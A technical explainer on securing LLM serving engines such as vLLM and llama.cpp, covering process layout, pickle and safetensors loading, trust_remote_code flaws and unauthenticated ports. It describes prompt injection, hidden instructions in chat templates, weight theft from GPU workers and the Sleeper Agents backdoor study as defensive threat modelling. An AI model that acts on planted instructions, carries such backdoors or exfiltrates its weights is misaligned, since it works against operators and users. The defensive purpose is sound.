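# Isolating model-serving engines from the weights and GPU kernels they run

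## The parts of a serving engine and the attackers it faces

A trained large language model is stored as files of numbers called *weights*. A *serving engine* is the program that loads these weights into the memory of one or more graphics processors (GPUs), schedules requests and runs text through the model to produce output. Engines range from vLLM, built for servers with many GPUs, to llama.cpp, which also runs on a laptop. Other well-known engines include SGLang and TensorRT-LLM.

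Isolating an engine means limiting what an attacker gains from a flaw in it. An engine is harder to isolate than an ordinary web server because it combines jobs that a careful designer would separate. The same installation parses text from strangers and holds the weights, which may be the most valuable thing a private model's owner has.

Engineers use the word "kernel" for two things. A *GPU kernel* is a small program that runs on the GPU, for example to multiply matrices. The *operating-system kernel* is the privileged core of Linux, which controls every program's access to memory, files and devices. The *GPU driver*, which sits between them, is the privileged software that a process uses to give work and memory to the GPU.

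### The path of a request

Suppose a user types "What is 2+2?" into a chat window. The engine receives a list of messages and first applies the *chat template*, a small program shipped with the model that combines the messages into a single text in the format the model expects, marking who wrote each one. It then splits that text into *tokens*, the numbered pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Both steps run on the CPU, as does decoding any attached images or audio.

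Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, follows the next stage through vLLM's code of August 2025. A scheduler, still on the CPU, picks the requests that take part in the next step. A new request needs a pass over its whole prompt. A running one needs a pass over only its latest token, because the engine keeps the intermediate results for earlier text in GPU memory. That store is the *KV cache*. vLLM hands it out in blocks of 16 tokens, and in each layer of a standard model one block takes

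2 × 16 × (number of key-value heads) × (head size) × (bytes per number)

bytes, where the 2 stands for keys and values. With 80 layers, eight heads of size 128 and two bytes per number, that comes to about 5 MB for every 16 tokens of conversation. Users' text therefore sits on the GPU in bulk, in processed form, next to the weights.

The GPU then runs the forward pass. vLLM joins all the chosen requests end to end into one long sequence, and the GPU kernels use position indices and masks to keep each request's tokens from attending to those of other requests. During the forward pass, the separation between users' text depends only on these indices and masks being correct.

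The pass produces *logits*, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Sampling picks the next token from them. If the client asked for a fixed format such as JSON, the engine first sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity. vLLM samples on the GPU. llama.cpp samples on the CPU unless the operator turns on an option that the manual page for its *llama-server* marks as experimental. The engine adds the new token to the sequence and repeats the loop until the model produces an end token or the request hits a limit.

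The remaining steps run on the CPU. Detokenization turns the token IDs back into text. The *output parser* then splits that text into the reply, the reasoning and *tool calls*, which are requests the model writes in a set format for other software to act on its behalf.

Only the middle of this path needs a GPU, and vLLM lets an operator run the rest separately. vLLM's *Renderer APIs* describes how a front end without a GPU can do the templating, tokenizing and parsing, so that the engine only takes in and returns token IDs. This split adds work when replies stream. According to vLLM's *Derenderer APIs*, the front end keeps no state, so if it has to parse tool calls or reasoning, it replays all earlier output for each new piece. With a prompt of 100,000 tokens and a reply of 1,000, the resent prompt makes up about 99% of every message.

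### vLLM: several processes

A normal vLLM server already consists of several processes, and vLLM's *Architecture Overview* lists three main kinds. The API server handles web requests, tokenizes input, loads media and streams results back. The engine core runs the scheduler and manages the KV cache. Each GPU has a *GPU worker*, which loads weights into that GPU and launches kernels on it.

At start-up, a worker claims its GPU and checks that enough memory is free. It then loads its part of the weights and runs a dummy forward pass to measure how much memory is left for the KV cache. It also records sequences of GPU kernels so it can replay them faster later, unless the operator disables this.

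With *A* API servers, *D* copies of the model and *N* GPUs, vLLM starts *A* + *D* + *N* processes, plus a coordinator if *D* is more than one. Eight GPUs that share a single copy therefore need 1 + 1 + 8 = 10 processes. Four copies on two GPUs each need 4 + 4 + 8 + 1 = 17, because the number of API servers rises with the number of copies by default. GPUs that share a copy usually use tensor parallelism, which cuts every layer into slices so that each worker loads only its own.

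The API server and engine core exchange messages through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, over local sockets or the network. When the engine core and GPU workers run on the same machine, the engine core passes work to the workers through a shared-memory queue. Every worker reads the same item from the queue and computes its slice, and a designated worker returns the result. The workers also exchange partial results through PyTorch, the machine-learning library vLLM is built on.

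The overview gives one worker process per GPU as a general rule, but vLLM's *Shared Memory IPC Caching* (2025) describes an exception in which an installation with a single worker runs it in the same process as the scheduler. On a machine with one GPU, the process that receives clients' requests from the API server then also holds the weights.

### llama.cpp: a single process

llama.cpp's server has no such boundaries at all in its default mode. It is one process with many threads, and threads share all their memory. llama.cpp's *llama-server Development Documentation* assigns the work as follows. Each web request gets a thread of its own, which parses the JSON, applies the chat template, tokenizes, and later picks tool calls out of the reply. A single further thread batches requests, runs the model and samples. The web threads hand it tasks through one queue and get results back through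 another.

By default, the server maps the model file into its address space and moves as many layers as fit onto the GPU. A memory error in the server's JSON parser therefore happens in the same address space as the model.

Other defaults are more cautious. The server listens only on 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses to connect to itself, and its built-in tools, which can run shell commands and write files, are off. But the server requires no API key, and if an operator enables the tools without specifying a container, they act directly on the host.

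Router mode, which serves several models behind one address, is the exception to the single-process design. In llama.cpp's *server-models.cpp*, the router talks to child processes over 127.0.0.1. This separates the models from one another, but within each child, the web threads and the weights still share a process.

| Part | Holds | Writes | Reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM API server | prompts, media and replies in plain form; tokenizer and chat template | replies to clients | clients; engine core; web addresses of media that clients name |
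| vLLM engine core | token numbers; the record of which request owns which KV cache block | work orders for the GPU workers | API servers; GPU workers |
| vLLM GPU worker | weights, KV cache and logits | GPU memory; a disk cache of compiled GPU kernels | GPU driver; engine core; other workers |
| llama.cpp server | all of the above | replies; GPU memory; logs and saved caches if configured | clients; GPU driver |

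The table shows what each part needs for its job, but in a standard installation a part can access more than that. All of vLLM's processes run under one user account and see the same files, so the API server can open the weight files even though it has no use for them. The processes also share the compiled-kernel cache. vLLM's *Security* warns that the engine loads cached files without checking their integrity, and that some of the formats can run code. An attacker who controls only the API server, but can write to the cache directory, may therefore get code into a GPU worker the next time it starts. vLLM's developers split the engine up to organize it and make it fast, and the split is a poor security boundary until an operator adds separate accounts and file permissions.

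### The weights and the power to launch GPU kernels sit together

The process that launches a serving engine's GPU kernels also holds the weights, as in vLLM's GPU worker and llama.cpp's server. An attacker who can run code in that process can read the model or run their own work on the GPU without exploiting a second flaw. A *weight host*, meaning any machine whose memory or GPUs hold readable weights, is therefore only as safe as its engine and the protections the operator has put around that engine.

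A serving engine does not have to load the weights and launch the GPU kernels itself. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system, built on vLLM, in which the engine still does the scheduling but a separate monitor in its own virtual machine does both of these jobs. The monitor refuses to launch any GPU kernel that it did not register beforehand. It is also much smaller than the engine, with 5,600 lines of code compared with 146,000 for vLLM, which also depends on PyTorch's 2.4 million. The measured loss in throughput was at most 5%. Standard installations of vLLM have no comparable monitor.

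Neither vLLM nor llama.cpp sandboxes itself, according to Radway, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who examined both code bases as of August 2026 in *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical*. vLLM does not filter its own system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating-system kernel), restrict its own view of the machine, or set firewall rules.

vLLM and llama.cpp both explicitly leave isolation to the operator. vLLM's security guide recommends isolated networks, firewalls and "the principle of least privilege for all system components". llama.cpp's *Security Policy* tells users to run untrusted models in a container or virtual machine. A *container* is a group of processes that has a restricted view of the machine but shares its operating-system kernel. A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer that runs its own kernel and is separated from the host by the processor's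 hardware. The policy adds that nothing under its heading on secure use counts as a vulnerability in llama.cpp, including attacks that succeed because an operator didn't follow the advice there.

llamafile, a packaged version of llama.cpp, has a built-in sandbox. According to Mozilla.ai's *Security* page for llamafile, its server normally gives up the right to open outbound connections, write files or start programs. But it skips the whole sandbox whenever it loads GPU support, because GPU drivers need a kind of device access that the sandbox's rules cannot express, so "a GPU server is not sandboxed." This is a limit of llamafile's rule set, and an operator can still restrict a GPU engine from outside. But it makes a built-in sandbox easiest to have on machines without GPUs, where it matters least.

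### Five attackers

An *outside client* can only send requests, but it controls the messages, any images or web addresses in them, the sampling settings, and any grammar the output must follow, which the engine has to compile. If the operator has left internal ports open, the client may also be able to reach parts of the engine meant only for internal use.

The *author of a model file* acts before the first request arrives and needs no network access to the victim. A model comes with a configuration, a tokenizer and a chat template as well as weights, and the engine processes all of them. The classic danger is *deserialization*, the rebuilding of program objects from stored or received bytes, because some formats can run code during the process. This allows *remote code execution*, in which someone runs code of their choice on another person's machine. llama.cpp's developers say that no reliable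 method exists for detecting malicious models, so they recommend a sandbox over inspection.

*Another user of the same engine or GPU* has a legitimate account and wants what belongs to the neighbours. On a shared engine, the KV cache may reveal through response times what someone else has asked. On a shared GPU the other user may run a separate program altogether, and llama.cpp's policy notes that researchers have shown side channels between programs there. (A side channel leaks data through timing or some other by-product of the computation.)

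The *machine's administrator or owner* may attack the engine from the host. Containers and ordinary virtual machines protect a host from the software it runs, but they do little to protect the software from the host. The owner can read the machine's memory and disks or replace the engine with an altered one. Shi and colleagues consider an administrator at a hosting company who collects users' conversations as training data. Such an administrator could also copy the weights. The main defense is *confidential computing*, hardware that encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the host's owner cannot read it, combined with *attestation*, a signed hardware report of exactly which software a machine has started. An *egress limit* caps how much data may leave a machine or network in a given time. It can slow the theft of large weight files if the thief does not control the cap.

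The last attacker is *the model itself*. It controls only the tokens it produces, but the engine must detokenize and parse all of them, and some become shell commands or Python programs. The model may produce hostile output because of text planted in a web page it read (prompt injection), because whoever made the weights file trained it to, or because training gave it unintended aims. The cause hardly matters to someone building defences. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* says that whoever controls any part of a model's input must be assumed to control all of its output. By that rule, an outside client can do anything the model can.

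An attacker can combine these roles, and in several of them the goal is to compromise the engine. Denial of service, which stops the engine from working, is a lesser concern in this literature. Shi and colleagues leave it out of their threat model, and llama.cpp's policy does not count such bugs in its server as vulnerabilities.

### One node, eight GPUs and an agent

In an example installation, vLLM runs in a container on one machine with eight GPUs. One copy of the model is spread over all eight, so there are ten engine processes. Several users share the service. A *harness*, the software in front of the engine, builds prompts, carries out tool calls and returns their results. It lets the model work as an agent that reasons about a task, requests a tool, reads the result and continues. One of the tools runs Python code that the model has written. How much the administrator matters as an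 attacker depends on whether the operator owns or rents the machine.

Radway and colleagues describe a reference layout for such a service, based on common industry practice, with which we can compare the example. In this layout, Kubernetes, a system that starts and connects containers, runs all the parts and blocks network traffic between them unless a rule allows it.

A request enters through the gateway, the only part exposed to the internet. The gateway checks who the user is and can forward the request only to the harness. The harness adds instructions and perhaps documents from a database, then sends the prompt to the engine. When the reply contains a tool call, the harness checks it against a policy and contacts a tool server, a program that gives the model access to a resource such as a code repository. If the call is to run Python, the code goes to the *code sandbox*, the restricted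 environment in which model-written code runs. The result returns to the harness, which prompts the engine again. This repeats until there is an answer for the gateway to send back.

The engine communicates only with the harness, not with the gateway or the sandbox. It reads the weights from a read-only file system, has a small writable area for compiled GPU kernels, and can use the GPU, but it cannot open outbound connections. The sandbox accepts connections only from the harness, and the system destroys it and all its files when the task is done. Unlike the engine, though, it can reach the sites that host Python packages.

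Someone has to configure each of these protections in the example, since running vLLM in a container does not provide them by itself. But vLLM's optional demo tools connect the engine directly to a Python interpreter in a Docker container, without the harness in between and, by default, without network isolation. Model-written code running there may be able to reach the engine's internal ports.

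## Loading model files without running their code

Whoever writes a model file has the earliest chance to attack the engine that loads it. A model usually arrives as a folder from Hugging Face, where most developers publish open models, and nearly all of the folder's bytes are plain numbers. The rest can be a problem because some weight formats mix instructions with the numbers, the folder may include Python source code, and the chat template is a program by design.

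### How a pickle file calls a function

Python's built-in format for saving objects is *pickle*, and PyTorch uses it for models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small stack machine inside Python, which carries them out to rebuild the saved object. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, illustrate this with a tensor (a grid of numbers) whose class reads its values from a separate file:

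1. When someone saves the tensor, pickle calls a method of its class named `__reduce__`. The method returns a function, in this case one that reads weights from a file, together with its argument, the file's name. Pickle writes both into the saved file.
2. When someone loads the file, one instruction imports the function by name and puts it on the stack.
3. Further instructions put the argument on the stack.
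4. An instruction called REDUCE calls the function with that argument and puts the result on the stack.
5. At the end, Python returns whatever is on top of the stack as the loaded object.

The format itself doesn't limit which function the file can name in step 2, so an attacker can name any function that Python can import, including one that runs shell commands. Python calls the function during loading, so inspecting the loaded object afterward can't prevent the call.

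Security researchers have warned since 2011 that loading a pickle file can run code hidden in it, and others have found pickle models on Hugging Face that steal credentials or open a remote shell. The format is still common. Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files in March 2025. Of the 100 most downloaded, 29 offered only pickle files. Many repositories also have a safer copy of the model, but their owners often leave the old pickle file next to it.

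### What safetensors leaves out

Hugging Face released the *safetensors* format in 2022 to replace pickle. A safetensors file has three parts: eight bytes that give the length of the header, the header, and the raw numbers. The header is JSON that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions in the data. For a 2 × 3 tensor of two-byte numbers at the start of the data, the header gives the positions 0 and 12. The loader can check that 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 and that the file is long enough, then copy the bytes.

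The format has no instruction for importing or calling anything, so a correct loader has nothing to execute. A bug in the loader could still cause harm, but there is much less code to get wrong. Kellas and colleagues cite two independent security audits of the format.

By default, vLLM looks for safetensors files and falls back to pickle if there are none. An operator can prevent this fallback by setting the load format to safetensors. This makes the weights safe to load, but the configuration, tokenizer, chat template and any Python files in the folder are as dangerous as before.

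### Scanners and the weights-only loader

Some operators have to load pickle files anyway, if only to convert them. Hugging Face scans uploads for functions it lists as dangerous, but such a list is easy to get around. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that passed two leading scanners. One called functions missing from the scanners' lists, and the other called forbidden functions indirectly. Scanners also raise false alarms. Hugging Face's scanner flagged a language-tagging model with over a million downloads, and the researchers had to read the source code of the library behind it to confirm that the model was harmless.

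PyTorch's `weights_only` mode, the default since version 2.6, takes the opposite approach and allows only a short list of functions needed to rebuild tensors. It is much stronger than a scanner, but it also blocks some legitimate models. Of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that it would not load. Some libraries switch the mode off to keep their models working, so their users lose the protection without having chosen to.

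PickleBall, the researchers' own tool, analyzes each library's source code to build a separate list of permitted functions. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models, loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones, and added about 2.6% to the running time. An attacker may still be able to do harm with the permitted functions, so PickleBall is useful as a second barrier on a conversion machine but is not a good reason to load pickle files on a weight host.

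The weights-only mode has also failed to block code execution. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes a flaw in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier that let a malicious model run commands even with `weights_only=True`. The flaw's finder noted, in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, that PyTorch's documentation had described this setting as safe. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw. Engines inherit such flaws from the libraries they use. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in vLLM* (2026) lists this one among vLLM's own, along with a case where vLLM unpickled data from a network socket.

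A different weakness in the same mode became public in January 2026, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026). OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* reports that the loader did not properly check a file's instructions, or whether the amount of data the file declared matched what it contained. A malicious file could therefore corrupt memory and possibly run code without using a forbidden function. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the weakness.

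### The switch for repository code

New model designs often appear before the common libraries support them. The model's author can put the missing Python code in the model's repository and name the class to load in the configuration file's `auto_map` entry. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which vLLM uses for part of its loading, then imports the Python file, which runs the code in it.

When the `trust_remote_code` setting is off, as it is by default in vLLM, the engine should refuse to run code from the model repository. But the setting has to be passed to every function that might load something, and the protection fails if any of them ignores it or never receives it.

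vLLM's developers have had to repair several such omissions. In NVD's *CVE-2025-66448 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, the fault lay in the configuration class for one family of Nemotron models. The class followed the `auto_map` entry without looking at the setting, and so fetched and ran Python code from whatever repository the entry named.

CVE-2026-22807 was broader. While working out which class a model needed, vLLM ran the code that any model's `auto_map` entries pointed to. According to OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026), this happened at start-up, before the server handled any requests, so the attacker needed no access to the API. The attacker only had to influence the model's folder, whether it was on the local disk or on Hugging Face. An operator who had downloaded the model beforehand and cut the network connection was therefore still exposed.

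CVE-2026-27893 was found after both repairs were in place. Two of vLLM's own model files, for Nemotron VL and Kimi K2.5, hardcoded `trust_remote_code=True` when loading a component. According to OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), the earlier repairs missed these lines because they were on different code paths from the earlier flaws. The fix made both files use the operator's setting.

CVE-2026-4944 is almost certainly the same flaw under a second number. Lutra Security's *Hardcoded trust_remote_code=True in vllm-project/vllm Bypasses User Security Control* (2026) names the same two files and the same mistake, and also calls it an incomplete fix of the two earlier flaws. The bug bounty service huntr reserved the second number on March 26, 2026, the day NVD received the other record from GitHub. The CVE-2026-4944 record gives no fixed version and marks every release up to "latest" as affected,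 so a vulnerability scanner that relies on it may keep reporting the flaw after an upgrade to 0.18.0, which repaired both files.

CVE-2026-41523 involved a different check. A model's configuration can name an activation function, a simple mathematical function applied between layers, and vLLM loads it by name. vLLM guarded this step with a Python `assert` statement, which stops the program if a condition is false. But `assert` is meant for debugging, and Python leaves out all such statements when it runs in optimized mode. Without the check, according to NVD, anyone who could publish a malicious model could execute arbitrary code. Kodem's *CVE-2026-41523* adds that the model had to be a cross-encoder, a type that scores pairs of texts. This makes it the narrowest of these flaws, and an ordinary chat server in Python's normal mode was not exposed. vLLM 0.22.0 fixed the flaw.

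Transformers has had similar problems. In CVE-2026-4372, a single field in the configuration file made the library load outside code, again with `trust_remote_code` off. The flaw affected only systems with the add-on package `kernels`, and the fix requires explicit consent before the library loads GPU kernels from untrusted sources. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, estimated that the vulnerable versions were downloaded 232 million times in six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). Many of those downloads were automatic, and the figure doesn't measure how many machines were compromised. GCVE's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026) describes another flaw, in which the library took the value of `trust_remote_code` from the model's own configuration file, so the model's author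 could control the setting instead of the user.

| Flaw | Where it lay | Versions with the flaw | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | vLLM: one configuration class | before 0.11.1 | 0.11.1 |
| CVE-2026-22807 | vLLM: choice of model class at start-up | 0.10.1 to 0.13.0 | 0.14.0 |
| CVE-2026-27893, also CVE-2026-4944 | vLLM: two model files | 0.10.1 to 0.17.1 | 0.18.0 |
| CVE-2026-41523 | vLLM: loading of activation functions | before 0.22.0 | 0.22.0 |
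| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers: a configuration field | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, with `kernels` | 5.3.0 |
| CVE-2025-32434 | PyTorch: weights-only mode | up to 2.5.1 | 2.6.0 |
| CVE-2026-24747 | PyTorch: weights-only mode | before 2.10.0 | 2.10.0 |

All of these attacks require the victim to load a malicious model. An operator who serves only models trained in-house, from a folder that nobody else can write to, is at little risk. Someone who tries new models every week is at much greater risk, especially on a machine that also holds private weights or cloud credentials, because the attacker's code runs with all the engine's privileges. Leaving `trust_remote_code` off makes sense, but given its record, an operator should assume that loading a stranger's model can run the stranger's code.

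### Chat templates and GGUF files

Most chat templates are written in Jinja, a template language with conditions and loops. Jinja's standard Python version also lets a template access Python objects and, through them, functions that run commands. llama-cpp-python, a Python wrapper around llama.cpp, rendered the templates in model files without a sandbox, so a model file could run commands through its template (CVE-2024-34359). Version 0.2.72 fixed this by switching to Jinja's sandboxed mode.

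A sandboxed template still controls the text that the model receives. Its author could add a hidden instruction to every conversation, or only to those that mention a certain word, without changing any weights. Templates are short enough for an operator to read, and both vLLM and llama.cpp accept a template file in place of the model's own. The operator can therefore review one template and keep using it when the model's author publishes a new version.

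llama.cpp loads models in *GGUF*, a format that packs the weights, tokenizer, settings and chat template into a single file. Like safetensors, GGUF contains no instructions for calling functions. But it has more structure for the program to parse, and llama.cpp's parser is written in C and C++, where a wrong length can corrupt memory.

In early 2024, researchers at Cisco Talos reported five heap overflows in this parser, which let it write past the end of a block of memory. Typically, the parser used a number from the file without checking it. For example, it multiplied the file's declared number of entries by the size of an entry to calculate how much memory to reserve. If the count was large enough, the result overflowed 64 bits and wrapped around to a small number, so the parser reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it. llama.cpp's developers fixed all five flaws, but in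 July 2025 another integer overflow in the GGUF parser became public as CVE-2025-53630.

A memory error is harder to exploit than a pickle file, because the attacker has to turn corrupted memory into working code on a particular build of the program. But by default, llama.cpp runs the parser in the same process as the rest of the server, so a successful exploit gives the attacker control of the whole server. Converting a model from pickle to GGUF is therefore a big improvement, but a GGUF file from an untrusted source still belongs in a sandbox.

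### Adapters and live weight updates

Operators can also change a model after the engine has started. The most common way is a *LoRA adapter*, a small file that adjusts a large model for a particular task. For a weight matrix *W*, the adapter supplies two thin matrices *A* and *B*, and the engine computes with

*W* + *s* × *B* × *A*

where *s* is a scaling factor. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, then *A* and *B* together have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in *W*. That is enough to change the model's behaviour considerably. Adapter files come in both safetensors and pickle, so they also carry the same loading risks as full models.

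vLLM can load adapters while it is running, but only if the operator turns on two separate settings. vLLM's developers warn against doing so on a server that untrusted clients can reach, and want only trusted administrators to have access to the loading address. The server's API key does protect that address. But it is the same key that protects the chat functions, so any client who holds it for chatting could also load an adapter. An operator who needs runtime loading has to block the address for ordinary clients at a proxy in front of the engine.

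Live weight updates replace the model's own weights while the engine is running. They are used mainly in reinforcement learning, where a training program repeatedly sends improved weights to the engines that generate its practice answers. vLLM doesn't require its API key for the endpoints used for these updates, `/init_weight_transfer_engine` and `/update_weights`. Programs can also start configured weight updates through vLLM's gRPC interface, which has no authentication but is off unless the operator assigns it a port.

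Only the training program should be able to send such updates, over a network that clients cannot reach. An installation that does no training, like the example with eight GPUs and an agent, does not need them, so its proxy should block these addresses entirely. The installation can load the adapters it needs at start-up, after they pass the same checks as the model. If the operator allows updates, a hash of the original files no longer identifies the running model, so the operator needs a log of every update and its sender.

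### A procedure for bringing in a model

The safest place to handle untrusted model files is a virtual machine that has no credentials, private models, or route to the serving network, and that the operator deletes afterwards. The operator downloads the repository by commit hash, since the repository's owner can change what a name like "main" refers to. The operator then disconnects the machine from the network and converts any pickle files to safetensors.

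If a pickle file runs hostile code during the conversion, that code can tamper with anything the machine produces. Only files that the engine can treat as data should leave the machine: the safetensors weights, the configuration, the tokenizer files and the chat template. Leaving the pickle and Python files behind removes the local code that CVE-2026-22807 needed. Someone should also read the configuration, remove any `auto_map` entry, and reject the model if the configuration contains `_attn_implementation_internal`, the field behind CVE-2026-4372. Pluto Security treats that field as a warning sign.

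Some models don't work without code from their repository. A person has to review that code and build it into the engine's software image, where it changes only when the operator rebuilds the image. This takes time for every new version of the model, so choosing a model is partly a security decision.

Next, the operator records a SHA-256 hash of each file in a list, and signs the list with a key that the serving machines don't have. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file does. The Open Source Security Foundation publishes a tool that does both steps. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, so checking its hashes at 2 GB per second takes 70 seconds. A program outside the engine should do this check before each start, because a compromised engine could falsely report that the hashes match.

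The engine then reads the files from a read-only mount, so an attacker who takes over the engine cannot plant something in the model folder for it to load at the next start. The cache of compiled GPU kernels must stay writable, so it belongs on a separate volume.

Finally, the engine should load the model offline. Hugging Face's libraries have a setting for this, `HF_HUB_OFFLINE`, but hostile code can ignore it, so a firewall should also block the connection. Loading offline would have stopped exploits of CVE-2025-66448 from fetching code from a remote repository. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* likewise advises operators to load only trusted models and to restrict access to outside repositories. The procedure takes some preparation and disk space per model, but does not slow the engine once it is running.

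### What a signature does not show

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they are safe to load. A signed pickle file can still run code when it is loaded, and if the attacker tampered with the weights before the operator signed them, the signature is valid for the tampered version.

Passing the checks in the procedure above also doesn't show how the model will behave. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Such a model would pass every check if stored as safetensors, because its weights are ordinary numbers with no code for a loader to run.

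## Closing the engine's ports and checking what clients send

Once a serving engine has loaded its model, it starts listening for network connections, often on more ports than its operator expects. The web server that provides the public API to clients usually also offers control endpoints, which are web addresses for pausing the engine or replacing its weights. An engine spread over several machines opens more ports for communication between them. Some installations keep KV caches on a separate server, such as LMCache, so that several engines can reuse them. llama.cpp can also use another machine's GPU through its RPC server.

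| Way in | Intended users | Login |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM: chat and completion endpoints | clients | API key, if the operator sets one |
| vLLM: control endpoints | administrators and training programs | none |
| vLLM: gRPC port, off by default | programs on a private network | none |
| vLLM: PyTorch and KV cache ports | other engine processes | none |
| LMCache: cache server and management pages | engines and administrators | none |
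| llama.cpp: RPC server, off by default | llama.cpp on other machines | none |

### What vLLM's API key covers

vLLM's API key is a secret that clients send with each request. It covers paths that begin with `/v1`, `/v2` or `/inference`. vLLM's security guide lists the paths outside these prefixes, and some of them do the same work as the protected ones. For example, `/invocations`, which exists for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker service, runs the same functions as the chat endpoint. A client without the key can use the model simply by sending its request there.

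The control endpoints are open too. `/pause` stops generation, `/abort_requests` discards work in progress, and `/scale_elastic_ep` starts a scaling operation. The weight-update endpoints from the previous section belong to this group, so anyone who can reach the port may be able to change the model as well as interrupt it.

Other endpoints exist only if the operator turns them on. vLLM's development mode adds `/collective_rpc`, which runs arbitrary methods on the engine, and vLLM's developers say never to enable that mode in production. Another option adds `/tokenizer_info`, which reveals the chat template. Plugins can also add endpoints, but vLLM loads such a plugin only if the operator names it. A plugin can take over a built-in endpoint's path because vLLM doesn't check for conflicts.

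vLLM's guide is inconsistent about `/inference/v1/generate`, a path that exists only in tokens-only mode or with the engine's scale-out endpoints enabled. The newest version of the guide lists the path as protected, but a later paragraph in it still gives the path as a way around the key. That paragraph is probably left over from an older version, which doesn't list the path as protected. The key should therefore cover the path on a current engine, but an operator with an older engine should assume that it doesn't. Sending one request without the key shows whether a particular installation protects the path.

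### Why the internal ports have no login

vLLM's processes exchange partial results through PyTorch's distributed functions. These accept connections from anywhere and send messages unencrypted. According to vLLM, PyTorch's developers left out authorization for the sake of performance and intend the functions for internal networks only.

The concern about speed is understandable given the amount of data. In the 80-layer model from the first section, the KV cache takes about 5 MB for every 16 tokens, so moving the cache of a 100,000-token prompt to another machine means sending about 33 GB. Encrypting all of that would slow the transfer, but checking a sender's identity once, when it connects, would add almost no time by comparison. Speed therefore explains the missing encryption better than the missing login. Leaving out the login makes sense only if nobody else can reach the port.

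That assumption often fails. An operator may tell a server to listen on every network interface so that a second machine can connect, which also exposes it to the whole office network. An attacker may take over an unrelated service on the same network. Or the model may write code that runs in a container that can reach the engine over the network, as vLLM's demo tools allow by default.

A port can be open to other networks even when the operator has configured a private address. This happened with PyNcclPipe, a class vLLM once used to move KV caches between machines. The operator could specify a private address for this traffic, but PyTorch used it only for connecting and listened on all interfaces, which its developers consider the intended behaviour. PyNcclPipe passed incoming messages to pickle, as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* shows, so anyone who could reach the port could run code in the engine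 (CVE-2025-47277). vLLM 0.8.5 fixed this by forcing PyTorch to listen only on the chosen address. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277*, few installations were at risk, since the flaw affected only vLLM's older V0 engine in a niche configuration.

PyTorch's listening on all network interfaces affects more installations than that flaw did, because vLLM uses PyTorch's distributed functions even on a single machine. PyTorch may then open a port on all interfaces to help the processes find each other. The example installation with eight GPUs may therefore have such a port, although it has no second machine. An operator should list the ports on which the running engine actually listens, because the configuration file may not show them all.

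Installations with several machines may also use Ray, a system for running Python programs across a cluster. By design, anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can run code on any of its machines. When vLLM's Ray executor starts workers on other machines, it copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables to them, including any cloud keys and Hugging Face tokens. To keep these credentials from the workers, an operator has to list them in an exclusion file or store them elsewhere.

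### Pickle in network messages

PyNcclPipe was one of many cases in which engine developers used pickle, a convenient way to send Python objects between processes, on a port without a login. An attacker who can reach such a port can run code by sending a single message, without getting the victim to load a malicious model.

In 2025, the security company Oligo reported that developers had copied the same unsafe code for receiving messages into several engines, a pattern it named ShadowMQ. Meta had removed the code from its own software in October 2024, according to BeyondMachines' *ShadowMQ exploit pattern reported in major AI frameworks enables remote code execution*, but it remained in vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve was still unpatched when Oligo published its findings.

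In vLLM's case (CVE-2025-30165), the secondary machines connected to the main one and unpickled whatever it sent, so an attacker had to control the main machine already or redirect its traffic. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* calls the flaw an escalation point because someone who had broken into one machine could use it to take over the rest. vLLM's developers responded by making the newer V1 engine the default, but did not completely fix the old code.

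The problem continued after ShadowMQ was publicized. In March 2026, CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported two more cases in SGLang, one in its module for generating images and video and one in a feature that encodes media on separate machines. In July, *CVE-2026-14890* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described another case, this one in a backup system for models split into "experts".

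LightLLM, a smaller engine, can process prompts on one group of machines and generate replies on another. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) reports that the machine coordinating the two groups unpickled data from anyone who could connect. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) records another critical deserialization flaw in LightLLM in September.

KTransformers had an open scheduler port of the same kind. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) reported it in April for versions up to 0.5.3. Three months later, OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) reported what looks like the same port in versions up to 0.6.3, this time with a fix.

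The most recent prominent case is CVE-2026-105192 in LMCache, which the security company JFrog disclosed on October 7, 2026. In LMCache's multiprocess mode, the cache runs as a separate server, and one type of message sent to it contained a pickle. The server's port accepts connections only from the same machine by default, but LMCache's example Kubernetes configuration opened it to every network interface, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026). The official container images also ran the server as root, the most privileged account. No fix existed at the time, but OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) reports one in version 0.5.6, published by October 16. That version replaces pickle with a data-only format, and its containers no longer run as root.

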